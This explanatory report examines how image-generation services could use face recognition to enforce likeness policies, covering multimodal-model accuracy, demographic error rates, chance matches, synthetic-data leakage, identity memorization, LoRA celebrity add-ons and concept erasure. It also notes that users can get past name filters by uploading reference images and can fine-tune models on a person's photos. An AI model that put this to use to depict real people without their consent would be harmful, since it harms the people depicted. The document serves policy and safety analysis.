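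NIST's verification and search tests use photographs, so their error rates can't be applied to cartoons or paintings. Research on infrared pictures gives some idea of how well recognisers match images of different kinds. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) compared colour photos with infrared and thermal images of the same people. A recogniser trained only on colour photos did worse than a version of the same network adapted to the other kinds of image, and both did worst on thermal images. Drawings differ from photographs in other ways, since an artist may exaggerate a nose or leave out most of the skin. A provider that wants to catch recognisable cartoons would probably also need to adapt its recogniser, and would certainly need to test it on cartoons.

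Photorealistic generated faces should cause fewer problems. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) included one recognition network trained on HyperFace, a synthetic dataset. It correctly classified 92.8% of pairs of real photographs, compared with 97.3% for a network of the same design trained on real faces. Much of what distinguishes one synthetic face from another must therefore also distinguish real people. This evidence is indirect because the test did not compare generated likenesses with photos of the people they depicted.

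### Can a multimodal model do the job?

Many providers already check uploads with a multimodal model, so it would be convenient if the same model could tell whether two faces belong to the same person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested 27 open models on this task using six standard sets of photos, each with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The best multimodal model was Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B.

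| Test set | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photos (LFW) | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Celebrities, both photos frontal (CFP-FF) | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Celebrities, one frontal and one profile (CFP-FP) | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Large differences in pose (CPLFW) | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Large differences in age (CALFW) | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Photos up to 30 years apart (AgeDB-30) | 66.0% | 98.3% |
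| Average | 81.1% | 97.3% |

Qwen2-VL-7B did fairly well on easy pairs but much worse when a person had aged. Several other models scored almost exactly 50%. Larger models did better only up to a point, and Qwen2.5-VL did worse with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion.

A yes-or-no answer also gives the provider no threshold to adjust. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) instead asked nine open models for a score from 0 to 100. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. FaceLLM-8B, a model with extra training on faces, had the lowest rate on the IJB-C benchmark, at 5.1%, and the best general model had 8.5%. On the RFW benchmark, their rates were 29.5% and 34.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of pictures per person.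 IJB-C has about 20 on average, and averaging scores over many pairs of pictures reduces noise. An image service often has only one uploaded portrait to compare.

The scores were also too coarse for strict thresholds. The researchers dropped one model because it gave only two distinct scores. Only four models produced scores fine enough to measure performance at one false match in 1,000, and NIST's verification tests use thresholds 100 to 1,000 times stricter.

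Comparing faces with a multimodal model is also slow. Testing one model on 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, many of them involving dozens of images, took about 20 days on an Nvidia H100 chip. With a dedicated recogniser, a provider computes each embedding once and can then compare it with millions of others by simple arithmetic. A multimodal model used this way must process both pictures again for every comparison, which makes it too slow to search a large gallery.

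Newer models haven't closed the gap in the tests so far. The infrared study by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested more recent open models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and the adapted recogniser beat all of them. The recogniser trained only on colour photos beat them in most tests too. On thermal images, one Qwen3-VL model had a lower equal error rate than the colour-trained recogniser, but the recogniser found more genuine matches when the researchers allowed only 1% false matches.

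All three studies tested only open models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel explain that their datasets' licences did not allow them to use commercial ones. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are much more capable than the small open models tested, and they may well be better at comparing faces. A provider with a gallery would still gain little from using one as its recogniser, since dedicated software is cheap and has published error rates at strict thresholds. Multimodal models are more useful for the evidence around a face, such as a name in a caption, although a famous scene can mislead them, as it did in Mandela-Bench. Commercial assistants may also refuse to name a person they recognise.

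### Twins, lookalikes and blended faces

Grother finds that high scores between supposedly different people in the gallery of 12 million mugshots come mainly from clerical errors, where one person appears under two identities, and from twins and siblings. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population and fraternal twins another 2.4%. Apple puts the false match rate of Face ID, the iPhone's face unlock, at about one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

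If one identical twin registers a refusal with an image service, the other may be unable to use her own face. Raising the threshold enough to separate them would make the software miss many ordinary photos of both. For a likeness policy, though, this match may not be an error, because anyone who knows only one twin would recognise her in a video of the other. An invented face can also resemble a real woman so closely that her colleagues would name her. Matching that face to her is a false match by NIST's definition, but she might be glad that the service blocked the image.

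Blended faces are harder to match because they belong to two people. Grother describes how someone can merge their own photo with an accomplice's and submit the result with the accomplice's passport application, so that both resemble the passport picture. Software can detect such blends from the image alone if it was trained on the same blending tool, but it doesn't generalise to new tools. Comparing the blend with a fresh photo of one of the two people works more broadly, since the software can then look for differences in identity as well as traces of editing. Border guards can photograph the traveller for this comparison, but a service that receives a blend of a film star and a stranger, like the one alleged in the dispute over Peng Yuchang, has only the blend and its gallery. The more of the stranger's features the blend contains, the more likely it is to score below the threshold for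 matching the star, even if fans still recognise him.

### Differences between demographic groups

A single threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that this happens even with excellent photos, for instance because the training data contained too few people from a group for the network to learn to tell them apart well. To measure the effect, NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall.

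Grother reports that one algorithm, from the company Innovatrics, falsely matched pairs of men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, once in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam, and once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. The rate for Ghana is about 15 times that for Poland.

The make-up of the gallery also affects the accuracy of a search. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), searches for women who were not in the gallery wrongly returned a match about 200 times as often when the women were East Asian as when they were European. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which gave only about three times as many chances of a false match. For West African women the rate was 19 times the European one, although the gallery held only 10,675 of them. Most of the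 difference must therefore come from the algorithm.

These tests used photos of real people. If the results also hold for invented faces, users who ask for invented characters of East Asian or West African appearance will be falsely blocked far more often. The service can't easily fix this by setting a separate threshold for each group because, as NIST points out, a system usually can't adjust to the person in the photo. A higher threshold for everyone would reduce false blocks but let through more images of real people, including people from groups that already had few false matches.

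False non-matches vary between groups for a different reason, mostly photo quality. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, too much light can wash out fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures tall and short people at an angle. A provider can ask for a well-lit photo when someone enrols, but it can't control the pictures other people upload of them. A person who appears mostly in badly exposed snapshots therefore gets less protection.

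Multimodal models can also be much more accurate for some ethnic groups than for others. On RFW, a benchmark with equally many pairs from four ethnic groups, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 76.7% of pairs labelled Caucasian but only 60.4% of those labelled African. The dedicated recogniser scored between 97.7% and 99.3% for all four groups. On IJB-C, by contrast, Öztürk and colleagues found that five of eight models had their highest equal error rate on Caucasian faces. But they had only 670 to 800 comparisons for each of the other groups, against 5,000 for Caucasians, so the RFW result is better evidence of how these models' accuracy differs between groups.

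## How often does a generated face match a real stranger by chance?

Face recognition software can match an invented face to a real person by chance, just as it sometimes matches two real strangers. A service that screens generated faces compares each one with everyone in its gallery, so even a tiny false match rate can produce many false blocks.

### Adding up the chances

Call the number of people in the gallery *N* and the false match rate *FMR*. An invented face then matches *N* × *FMR* of these people on average. The probability of at least one match is easiest to get from the opposite case. One comparison correctly returns no match with probability 1 − *FMR*. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the others, all *N* return no match with probability (1 − *FMR*)<sup>*N*</sup>. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*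 therefore gives the formula

$$P(\text{at least one match}) = 1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^{N}$$

When *N* × *FMR* is far below 1, the probability is almost equal to the average.

Suppose a service checks each generated face against a gallery of 10,000 celebrities and politicians, with a false match rate of one in a million. An invented face would have a 0.995% chance of matching at least one of them and being wrongly blocked. If users generated ten million images with one invented face each, the service would wrongly block about 99,500 of them.

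With a gallery of a million people, the average rises to one match per face and the probability to 63.2%, so the service would block 6.3 million of the ten million images. (The other 37% get through because some faces match two or three people and others match nobody.)

The service can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold. To get back to 1% with a gallery of a million, it needs a false match rate of about one in 100 million. Good software can achieve this on good photos. In NIST's 2023 mugshot searches, the best algorithm found nearly everyone at a false match rate of about one in 530 million, calculated with the formula. But it missed far more people photographed in profile, so a service that uses a stricter threshold to avoid false blocks will let through more poor-quality pictures of people it is supposed to protect.

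Some search algorithms don't follow the formula. According to NIST, a significant minority don't treat a search as *N* separate comparisons, and some adjust their scores so that false matches don't increase with gallery size.

### Where the formula goes wrong

If the comparisons are not independent, the average number of chance matches per face is still correct, but the probability of at least one match is not. A generated face with very ordinary features may resemble several people in the gallery, while an unusual one may resemble nobody. If the chance matches with 10,000 people always came in groups of five, the average would still be 0.01 per face, but the service would flag only 0.2% of faces instead of 1%.

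The formula also uses one false match rate for the whole gallery. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) extended it to groups with different rates. Most false matches occur within a group, so the make-up of the gallery matters even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. With a gallery of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and a false match rate of one in a million within each sex and zero between them, the service would block 0.9% of invented men but only 0.1% of invented women.

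Drozdowski and colleagues tested their version of the formula on photos of about 13,000 people, using ArcFace. Pairs of women produced almost four times as many false matches as pairs of men. But when men made up 90% of the gallery, searches for men produced more false matches than searches for women. The formula predicted the ratio between the sexes very well but somewhat overestimated how many searches would return a false match, as expected if matches tend to cluster.

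Some photos in a gallery can also produce far more false matches than others. In *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a study of synthetic face datasets, one photo of a person in a face mask was among the closest matches for images from several generators. The researchers suspect a bias in the recognition software. A provider could probably avoid quite a few false blocks with little effort by finding and replacing such photos in its gallery.

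### A test on nine synthetic datasets

Developers increasingly train face recognition software on large datasets of synthetic faces to avoid using photos of people who never agreed to it. This protects privacy only if the generated faces don't reproduce the real people whose photos were used to train the generator. Such reproduction is called identity leakage. The usual test for it is to pair each synthetic face with the closest real one and count the pairs that score above a match threshold. An image service would do essentially the same with its gallery.

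In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) ran this test on nine synthetic datasets with five recognisers. They set each recogniser's threshold so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people from LFW, a standard collection of web photos. The table gives the lowest and highest share of images flagged among the nine datasets for three of the recognisers. The third column is the number of people multiplied by 0.1%.

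| Real photos searched | People | Expected chance matches per face | Flagged by IResNet18 | Flagged by TransFace | Flagged by EdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,572 | 10.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WebFace4M | 205,990 | 206 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FFHQ | about 70,000 | 70 | 1.1–19.6% | 82.5–98.7% | 95.9–100% |
| CelebA | 10,177 | 10.2 | 0.2–1.6% | 51.2–96.2% | 97.4–99.8% |

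With ten or more expected matches per face, the formula predicts that the recognisers will flag over 99.99% of images in every row. This is about right for CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, and nearly right for EdgeFace throughout, but far too high for IResNet18 on CelebA. The flagged shares there imply that IResNet18's false match rate is between one in 630,000 and one in five million, although its threshold was supposed to give one in 1,000.

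The threshold may be part of the problem. LFW's standard test has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so a rate of 0.1% depends on about three of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because IResNet18 flagged everything on CASIA-WebFace at the same threshold, and CASIA-WebFace has almost the same number of people as CelebA. The pictures must also make a large difference. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that all nine synthetic datasets resembled CelebA least, even the two whose generators had trained on it. They don't explain why, but the way CelebA's photos are cropped might contribute.

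The arithmetic still shows how quickly false blocks increase with the size of the gallery. But a provider can't take a false match rate from someone else's test and expect it to hold. It would have to compare a large number of invented faces from its own generator against its own gallery and count the matches.

### Phantom leakage

Five of the nine synthetic datasets came from generators that had never used CASIA-WebFace, yet the recognisers matched practically every image in those five to someone in CASIA-WebFace. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this phantom leakage, meaning apparent leakage from photos the generator never saw. Some of the leakage could be real, because collections of web photos often include the same celebrities. But chance can explain why nearly every image matched, which this overlap can't.

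Anyone will have a fairly close match in a large enough collection. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which adding people to a gallery raised the scores between different people but hardly changed the scores between photos of the same person. So a high score for a generated face's closest match means little without knowing how high a real stranger's closest match would score.

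Borsukiewicz and colleagues built this comparison into a measure called Scaled Overlap. For each synthetic face, they find the most similar real face and record the score, averaged over the five recognisers. They do the same for each real face, leaving out other photos of the same person. Scaled Overlap is then

$$SO = 100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

where *f<sub>S</sub>*(*x*) describes how the synthetic faces' closest scores are distributed and *F<sub>R</sub>*(*x*) is the share of real faces whose closest score is below *x*. In plainer terms, it is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen synthetic face has a closer match than a randomly chosen real face has. If three synthetic faces have closest scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and three real ones have 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, the synthetic score is higher in three of the nine possible pairings, which gives a Scaled Overlap of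 33.

A value of 50 means that the synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another. Higher values are evidence of leakage. The researchers calculate the measure for single images and for identities. For each identity, they average the embeddings of all the images meant to show that person. The table compares the results with those of the flagging test, both averaged over the five recognisers.

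| Synthetic dataset | Real photos searched | Images flagged at the 0.1% threshold | Scaled Overlap, images | Scaled Overlap, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperFace | WebFace4M | 100% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | 68.4% | 21.3 | 38.8 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 100% | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 100% | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 100% | 53.7 | 93.3 |

The flagging test can't distinguish HyperFace from CemiFace, but Scaled Overlap clearly can. For each supposedly synthetic person in CemiFace, five of the 55 images were copies of a real photo given to the generator as the face to draw. Without these copies, Scaled Overlap was still 89 for identities but fell to 49 for images. CemiFace's generator had based its faces on the real ones it was given, much as a commercial generator does with a reference image.

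Scaled Overlap describes a whole dataset, so a score below 50 doesn't rule out a few very close copies. *Beyond Real Faces*, by several of the same researchers, named IDiff-Face as one of its two clearest cases of leakage, yet IDiff-Face scores only 38.8 here. Mislabelled photos can also hide leakage. If one person appears in the real dataset under two names, real "strangers" look more alike than they should, which lowers Scaled Overlap, so the researchers suggest a limit slightly below 50.

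### When the resemblance comes from training

There is also good evidence of real identity leakage, although some of the early evidence is weaker than it looks. *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021) used five face recognisers to compare faces from StyleGAN2 with the FFHQ photos that NVIDIA had used to train it. With ArcFace and SphereFace, a real and a generated face scored as slightly more alike, on average, than two real faces. With two others, they scored as slightly less alike, and the most accurate recogniser showed no significant difference.

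At a threshold where ArcFace falsely matched one in 1,000 pairs of real people, it matched real faces with generated ones 6.6 times as often. Tinsley and colleagues conclude that people in the training data run a higher risk of a false match. But they didn't compare the generated faces with real people outside the training data, who might have matched just as often. They also set StyleGAN2 to produce less varied faces, closer to its average face, which alone could make them resemble more people.

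Webster, Rabin and colleagues ran a better controlled test in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021), because they trained the generators themselves and knew whose photos they had used. They trained a separate network to recognise 8,631 people, including those in the generator's training set, for whom they used different photos. They generated about 17,000 faces and had the network match each one to the most similar of the 8,631 people. If the network picked the same person 20 times or more, they guessed that the person had been in the generator's training set.

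With a StyleGAN trained on 111 people, 69.5% of the guesses about who was in the training set were right, compared with 1.3% for random guessing, and the correct guesses covered 36.9% of the people in the set. With 880 people, 14.3% of the guesses were right, slightly better than the 10.2% expected by chance. A large and varied training set therefore gives people some protection from being identified, but less to those who appear in it often. In another test, the training set had about 300 photos each of 80 people and 20 photos each of 2,000 others. The 80 accounted for 56.2% of the guesses, though they made up 0.9% of the people the network could name.

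These generators were tiny by current standards. In large image models, the same effect would mainly apply to famous people, who have thousands of photos online, rather than to private strangers matched by chance.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked for leakage of training data in six published synthetic face datasets. They compared every synthetic image with every training photo and inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs from each dataset by eye. All six contained faces that several observers unanimously judged to show someone from the training photos. The six included DCFace, whose developers had already removed images that were too similar to the training data.

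Almost every synthetic image had a training photo that scored above the match threshold, but the researchers don't count this as proof of leakage. Some of the highest-scoring pairs showed young children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart. Other images didn't contain a face, and in some pairs the observers saw two different people. The study gives convincing evidence that leakage happens, but doesn't give a rate.

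Leakage isn't inevitable, even when a generator is trained on photos of only a few thousand people. In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on 3,602 photos of 2,547 patients with rare genetic diseases, and kept photos of 661 other patients for comparison. They set the threshold so that 1% of the comparison photos matched a training photo of someone with the same disease. At that threshold, only 0.13% to 0.17% of the synthetic faces matched, depending on the recogniser, so the synthetic faces resembled the training patients less often than other real patients did. Tinsley and colleagues lacked this kind of control, which a provider could use to test whether its own generator leaks.

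### Does an accidental double have a claim?

Even a generator with no leakage will produce faces that resemble real people. At a false match rate of one in a million, an invented face would match about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Most of these matches probably wouldn't fool anyone who knew the person, but some would. In *AI generated character(s) accidentally resembling real life people* (2025), a thread on Adobe's user forum, one person recalls generating an image that looked virtually identical to a close friend with no internet presence. This is only an anecdote, and nobody seems to have measured how often such matches happen, but a likeness policy needs to address them.

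One answer is that the policy should protect her, because a degrading video harms her equally whether the resemblance is deliberate or accidental. English courts have sometimes taken this view in libel cases. According to Press Gazette's *Spitting image* (2001), Artemus Jones won damages in 1910 over an article about a character who shared his name and whom the writer had thought imaginary.

The other answer is that nobody used her likeness, so she has no claim. An English court reached this result in 2001, in a case about a photograph. The Sunday Mirror had printed an advertisement for a pornographic website showing a model who, the claimant said, was her "spit and image". The judge, Morland, accepted that people who knew the claimant could reasonably have thought the model was her. The newspaper could not normally have defended itself by saying it had never heard of her, as the Law Gazette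 explains. But Morland rejected her claim because checking every picture for a resemblance to someone else would put an "impossible burden" on publishers, a phrase quoted in *O’Shea v MGN Ltd and Free4Internet Net Limited*. California's right of publicity also seems to exclude accidents, since the statute quoted in JD Supra's *Celebrity “Faces Off” Against Deep Fake AI App Over Right of Publicity* covers anyone who "knowingly uses" another person's likeness.

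Morland's argument works well when a service generates an image. The service can't search for a woman who is in no gallery, and a gallery of everyone would block nearly every invented face. The argument is much weaker after the woman complains, because the provider then has only one picture to consider, and a user who keeps publishing it knows about the resemblance. The model in the advertisement had also agreed to appear in it and had her own interest in being able to sell her picture. With an invented face, no model has agreed to appear or has such an interest, although the user who created the character may have put a lot of work into it.

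A sensible policy would probably allow accidental doubles by default and remove them on request when the picture could do real harm to the person it resembles, for instance because it is sexual or appears to show that person committing a crime. Removing every double on request would go too far, since thousands of people might be able to claim they look like the same harmless cartoon detective or shampoo model.

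A face match can't show the provider whether the resemblance was an accident. People complain because they look like the picture, so the match score is likely to be high either way. The prompt and any reference image would be better evidence, if the provider has kept them.

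## Which real people can an image model draw?

An image model can also draw a specific real person on request. If a user types "Barack Obama" into Stable Diffusion, the picture shows Obama, because the model learned his face from captioned photos in its training data. Researchers call this ability identity memorization, and it determines whom users can depict by typing only a name.

### Copying a photograph and learning a face

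Early research looked for something narrower, namely near-exact copies of single training photos. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each. Different random noise normally leads to different pictures, so they suspected a copy when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. They then measured the distance between the suspected copy *a* and a training image *b*:

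$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the colour values of the two images at the same position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of values. Identical images have a distance of 0, and the researchers counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy.

The researchers found 94 copies of training images, and 109 once they included those they recognised by eye. In 58% of the copies, the main subject was a recognisable person. One was the Wikipedia portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. Copies were rare, about one for every 3,200 captions, and mostly came from images that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Google's Imagen, a larger model, copied 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images the researchers tried.

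For a likeness policy, these copies matter less than a picture that Nasr and colleagues left out of their count. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced an entirely recognisable Obama, but the picture was more than 0.3 away from the closest training photos. The model had learned his face from many photographs, rather than copying one, and could put it into new scenes. A developer can prevent many exact copies by removing duplicates from the training data, but this leaves thousands of different photos of the same president.

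### How many photos does it take?

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the imitation threshold, which is the number of training images of a person a model needs before it can draw that person recognisably. Measuring it directly would require training the same model repeatedly with more and more photos of one person, which they estimate could cost about $10 million. So they instead compared people who already appeared in a model's training data different numbers of times.

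The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and searched the training captions for each name. Only about 60% of the images with a person's name in the caption showed that person, so they used a face recogniser to discard the rest. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person from prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X", and calculated the average cosine similarity between these pictures and the ten most similar training images. Finally, they sorted the people by number of training images and used an algorithm to find the first point where the similarity scores jumped.

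| Model | Training data | Threshold for celebrities | Threshold for politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 images | 449 images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION2B-en | 399 images | 284 images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION2B-en | 371 images | 302 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 images | 385 images |

LAION2B-en has 2.3 billion images, so 399 photos are only about one in six million. The method assumes that people with equally many photos are equally easy to learn. To check their estimates, Verma and colleagues also trained models on new subjects with different numbers of images, and got thresholds within 10% of the original ones. The four models are several years old, and a newer model with a different design or better captions may need fewer photos.

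The threshold describes a group of people, so it can't reliably predict whether a model can draw a particular person. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, investigated some of the exceptions. Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew the actor Thandiwe Newton well, although the initial count found only 172 images of her. That count had missed another 12,177 images that used the spelling "Thandie Newton". The model drew Cacee Cobb badly, although she appeared in 706 images. She was alone in only six of them, and perhaps the model could not match her name to the right face in group photos. This may also explain why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many photos of themselves alone as celebrities did.

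In the same study, 15 people rated how closely generated pictures of 40 celebrities resembled the real person. Their ratings agreed well with the similarity scores (correlation 0.85), but the threshold correctly predicted whether raters would find a celebrity recognisable for only 33 of the 40 (82.5%). A model whose developer kept everyone below the threshold could therefore probably still draw some of them.

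The number of photos the developer had collected of a person also matters more than how famous that person is when someone types the name. Photo counts in LAION2B-en range from zero to 362,388 for Donald Trump. The actor Ayo Edebiri has only 19, though a newer collection would probably contain far more. Most private people probably have far fewer photos than these thresholds.

### Testing a model with names alone

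Outsiders usually can't count how many photos of a person a model was trained on, because most companies don't publish their training data. They could compare generated pictures with real photos of the person, but someone who wants to know whether a model can draw them may not want to upload a photo. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a name.

When a prompt contains an unfamiliar name, an image model typically makes up a face to fit the gender, ethnicity and age that the name suggests. With different random noise, it makes up a different face. If the model has learned the person's face, all the pictures should show that face. Alper and colleagues therefore measure how consistent the faces are across pictures.

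The dataset has 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, ranging from world-famous to obscure by page views. Each name has an altered version that replaces each part with the most similarly spelled name starting with the same letter. Jodie Foster becomes Jolie Fuster, and Idris Elba becomes Idrus Elga. None of the altered names matched any of about 190,000 people with Wikipedia pages, so the models were unlikely to have learned a face for them.

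For each name, the researchers generated *k* = 4 pictures with the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. They used ArcFace to turn each face into an embedding *e<sub>i</sub>* of length 1. The average of the four embeddings is *ē*. The first score, dispersion, is the average squared distance from this average:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

For four embeddings of length 1, dispersion equals 0.75 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures. An average similarity of 0.6 gives a dispersion of 0.30, and an average of 0.2 gives 0.60. Low dispersion suggests that the model has learned a face for the name.

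Some models produce much the same face for many unfamiliar names, which also gives low dispersion. The second score, centroid similarity, helps to detect this by comparing names with one another:

$$s_{\mathrm{cen}}=\max_{\hat e'}\ \hat e\cdot\hat e'$$

Here *ê* is the average embedding for the name, rescaled to length 1, and *ê′* is the rescaled average for any other name in the dataset. The score is the name's similarity to its closest neighbour. Two unfamiliar names that suggest the same kind of person tend to have almost the same average face, so both score high. A name whose face the model has learned should score lower, because no other name should share that face.

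To test the scores, Alper and colleagues compared the generated faces with a real photo of each person. More famous people tended to have closer likenesses, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. The first column of figures in the table shows how much of the variation in likeness the two scores together predicted. The other columns give the AUC, which measures how well the scores separated real names from altered ones. AUC is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen real name as more likely to have a learned face than a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing gives 0.50.

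| Model | Variation in likeness predicted | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The test works very well for famous people on SDXL-Base, a version of Stable Diffusion. The lower figures for all names may not be mistakes, because a model that has never learned an obscure person's face should treat the real name like the altered one. For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, or about chance. But the AUC of 0.76 for the whole less famous half suggests that SDXL-Base has learned the faces of quite a few people who are far from famous.

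The models differ a lot in how well they draw the same person. For the actor Casey Wilson, both SDXL models produced faces that scored above 0.37 for similarity to her real photo, while the Flux models' faces scored below 0.07. Users have speculated that the developer of Flux rewrote its training captions or removed names from them. If so, a developer could keep photos of people in the training data and still make it harder to generate their faces by name. The test is also weaker on Flux and SDXL-Turbo, probably because their pictures vary less, which makes dispersion less informative.

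The face a model consistently draws for a name isn't always that of the intended person. Michael Jordan, for example, is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher, and the scores can't show which of them the model has learned. Alper and colleagues advise against treating the result for a single name as conclusive. The test may be more useful to a provider for screening long lists, since it takes between a few seconds and a few minutes per name on one graphics card. The provider could then block the names that score as learned or check them by hand.

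Such a list would probably be less reliable for some groups. About three quarters of the people in NAMESAKES are white, and 60% are men. On SDXL-Base, the scores predicted 60% of the variation in likeness for white people but 39% for Black people. On Flux1-Dev, they predicted 44% for men but only 15% for women. How well the scores separated real from altered names did not follow this pattern. On SDXL-Base, they did this best for Black people, with an AUC of 0.96, although the dataset included few of them.

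The face recogniser may be part of the problem. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate the likeness in SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 celebrities. Their ratings correlated with the recogniser's scores at 0.74 for white celebrities, 0.44 for Black and 0.36 for Asian. So when the person is Black or Asian, a low score from the recogniser is weaker evidence that people wouldn't recognise the face.

### When the user supplies the face

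Private people are partly protected because models haven't learned their faces, but this protection disappears when users can upload a reference image. The model can copy the face from the upload even if its training data contained no photo of the person. Users can also leave the person's name out of the prompt, which gets the request past a filter that blocks names.

Users can also teach a model a new face through fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of pictures. Verma and colleagues point out that methods such as DreamBooth aim to do this with very few examples. Fine-tuning a model on one person takes far fewer photos than the hundreds they estimate a model needs to learn someone from a huge general collection.

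The result is often a small add-on file made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An image model's parameters are mostly arranged in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they contain only 16,000. Training adjusts just these, so the file is small and easy to share. Anyone who has the original model can load the add-on and draw the person in whatever scene they like.

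*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 models labelled as meant to generate a "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 440 downloads each. About 80% of the models used LoRA. In December 2024, the last month covered, users uploaded almost 2,400 new ones.

Some of these models depicted people who did not seem to be celebrities. Uploaders chose the labels, so a search for "Celebrity" would miss a model of a classmate under another label. Nobody can count the models that people make and keep private. One user had uploaded 975 models, but nearly half of the uploaders had shared only one, so making such a model is evidently not limited to a few experts.

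A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse add-ons and check reference images. Users can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model themselves, so there may be nobody to do either. A website that hosts add-ons can remove them, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Identity memorization still matters for famous people, because once a model has learned a face, users can depict that person without a photo, an add-on or technical skill. To prevent this, a provider can try to filter names or remove the learned faces from the model.

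### Removing a person from a trained model

Retraining a large model without photos of one person would be very expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called concept erasure, that change a model after training. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

One changes the noise that the model predicts, and then removes, when a prompt contains the name. To erase Barack Obama, a developer trains the model to make the same prediction for "Barack Obama" as the original model makes for a neutral phrase such as "a man". Training minimises

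$$\lVert \epsilon'(z,c_e)-\epsilon(z,c_a)\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon'(z,c_p)-\epsilon(z,c_p)\rVert^2$$

where *z* is a noisy picture, and *ε* and *ε′* are the noise predictions of the original and edited models. The name to erase is *c<sub>e</sub>*, the neutral phrase is *c<sub>a</sub>*, and *c<sub>p</sub>* is a prompt that should keep working as before. The left-hand term pushes Obama towards an ordinary man, and the right-hand term limits damage to everything else. This often works well but typically takes thousands of training steps.

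The other approach changes only the layers that connect words to parts of the picture, so that they respond to "Barack Obama" as they previously did to "a man". Developers can sometimes calculate the new parameters directly, without using noisy pictures. This is much faster, though it can be less stable.

To test an erasure, researchers usually prompt the model for pictures of the erased person and run them through a classifier such as the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which identifies celebrities in pictures. The less often it identifies the erased person, the better the erasure worked. They also generate pictures of other celebrities, whom the detector should still recognise.

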